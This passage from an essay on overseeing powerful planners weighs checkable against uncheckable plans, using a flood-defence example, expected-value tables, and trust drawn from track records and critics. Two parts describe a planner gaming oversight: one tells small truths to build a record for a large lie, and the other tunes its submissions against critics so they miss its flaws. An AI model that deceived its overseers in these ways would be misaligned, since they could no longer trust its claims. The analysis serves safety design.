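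Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Hydrologists could spend years auditing one model of a river, and the city could then use it to check hundreds of proposed flood defences. But because a planner's search favours defences that benefit from the model's mistakes, the model has to be more accurate than one used only to describe the river.

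Another safeguard is to compare events with the model's predictions. If a flood pump breaks, although pumps never break in the model, a monitoring system can raise an alarm and start a backup. The overseer can ask for a certificate that covers the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. Monitoring helps little if there is no backup, or if the error concerns something nobody measures.

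### What a checkable plan costs

Suppose an overseer can choose between two plans. He has checked the support for the first, which is worth 60. The second is worth 90 if its maker's claim about it is true and −200 if the claim is false, and he can't check which. If he believes the claim with probability p, the second plan is worth 90p − 200(1 − p) on average, or 290p − 200. This exceeds 60 only if p is greater than 260/290, or about 90%.

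The required level of trust depends on the alternatives and on how bad a false claim would be. Each row of the table changes one part of the example. The last two rows add a trial stage that costs 5 and never rejects a true claim. If the trial exposes a false claim, the overseer uses the checkable plan instead.

| Situation | Trust needed to prefer the uncheckable plan |
|---|---|
| Original example | 89.7% |
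| The checkable plan is worth only 10 | 72.4% |
| A false claim costs 2,000 instead of 200 | 98.6% |
| A trial stage exposes 80% of false claims | 69.5% |
| A trial stage exposes 10% of false claims | 90.5% |

A trial that exposes most false claims makes the uncheckable plan much more attractive. If the harm usually appears too late for the trial to catch it, the overseer needs slightly more trust to accept the plan than he would without a trial, because he gives something up to run the trial and learns very little from it.

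The overseer can sometimes base this trust on the planner's past performance. If a planner has made 28 similar claims and all of them proved true, the overseer can be 95% confident that at least 89.7% of such claims are true. If a false claim would cause a loss of 2,000, he needs about 210 true claims in a row. This assumes that the new claim is like the old ones, but a planner can build the same record by telling the truth about small matters in order to lie about a large one.

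Critics can also raise the overseer's trust in a plan he can't check. Suppose he starts with 80% trust in the planner's claim, and his critics find a flaw in 70% of false claims and never in true ones. If they find nothing, his trust rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 93%, and he should choose the uncheckable plan. But suppose the planner tried many versions on similar critics and submitted the most convincing one, so the overseer's critics catch only 20% of false claims. If they find nothing, his trust should rise to only about 83%. The uncheckable plan is then worth about 42 on average, less than the checkable one, but an overseer who still assumes a 70% detection rate will choose it.

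The main practical question is how much value people give up by insisting on checkable plans, and there is little evidence on it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicitly written software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He would use ordinary software where it is good enough, but he expects people will still want the less transparent system for some tasks. A company that refuses such systems may lose customers to one that accepts them. Yudkowsky raises a more serious version of this problem, in which one developer limits itself to a safe but weak system and another builds the dangerous one a few months later.

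The comparison also assumes that −200 includes everything lost if the claim is false. A company that makes hundreds of such choices can recover from one bad plan and trust the next planner less. If a failure would prevent people from making any later choices, the loss must also include the value of those choices, and the trust required may be higher than any record of past claims could justify.
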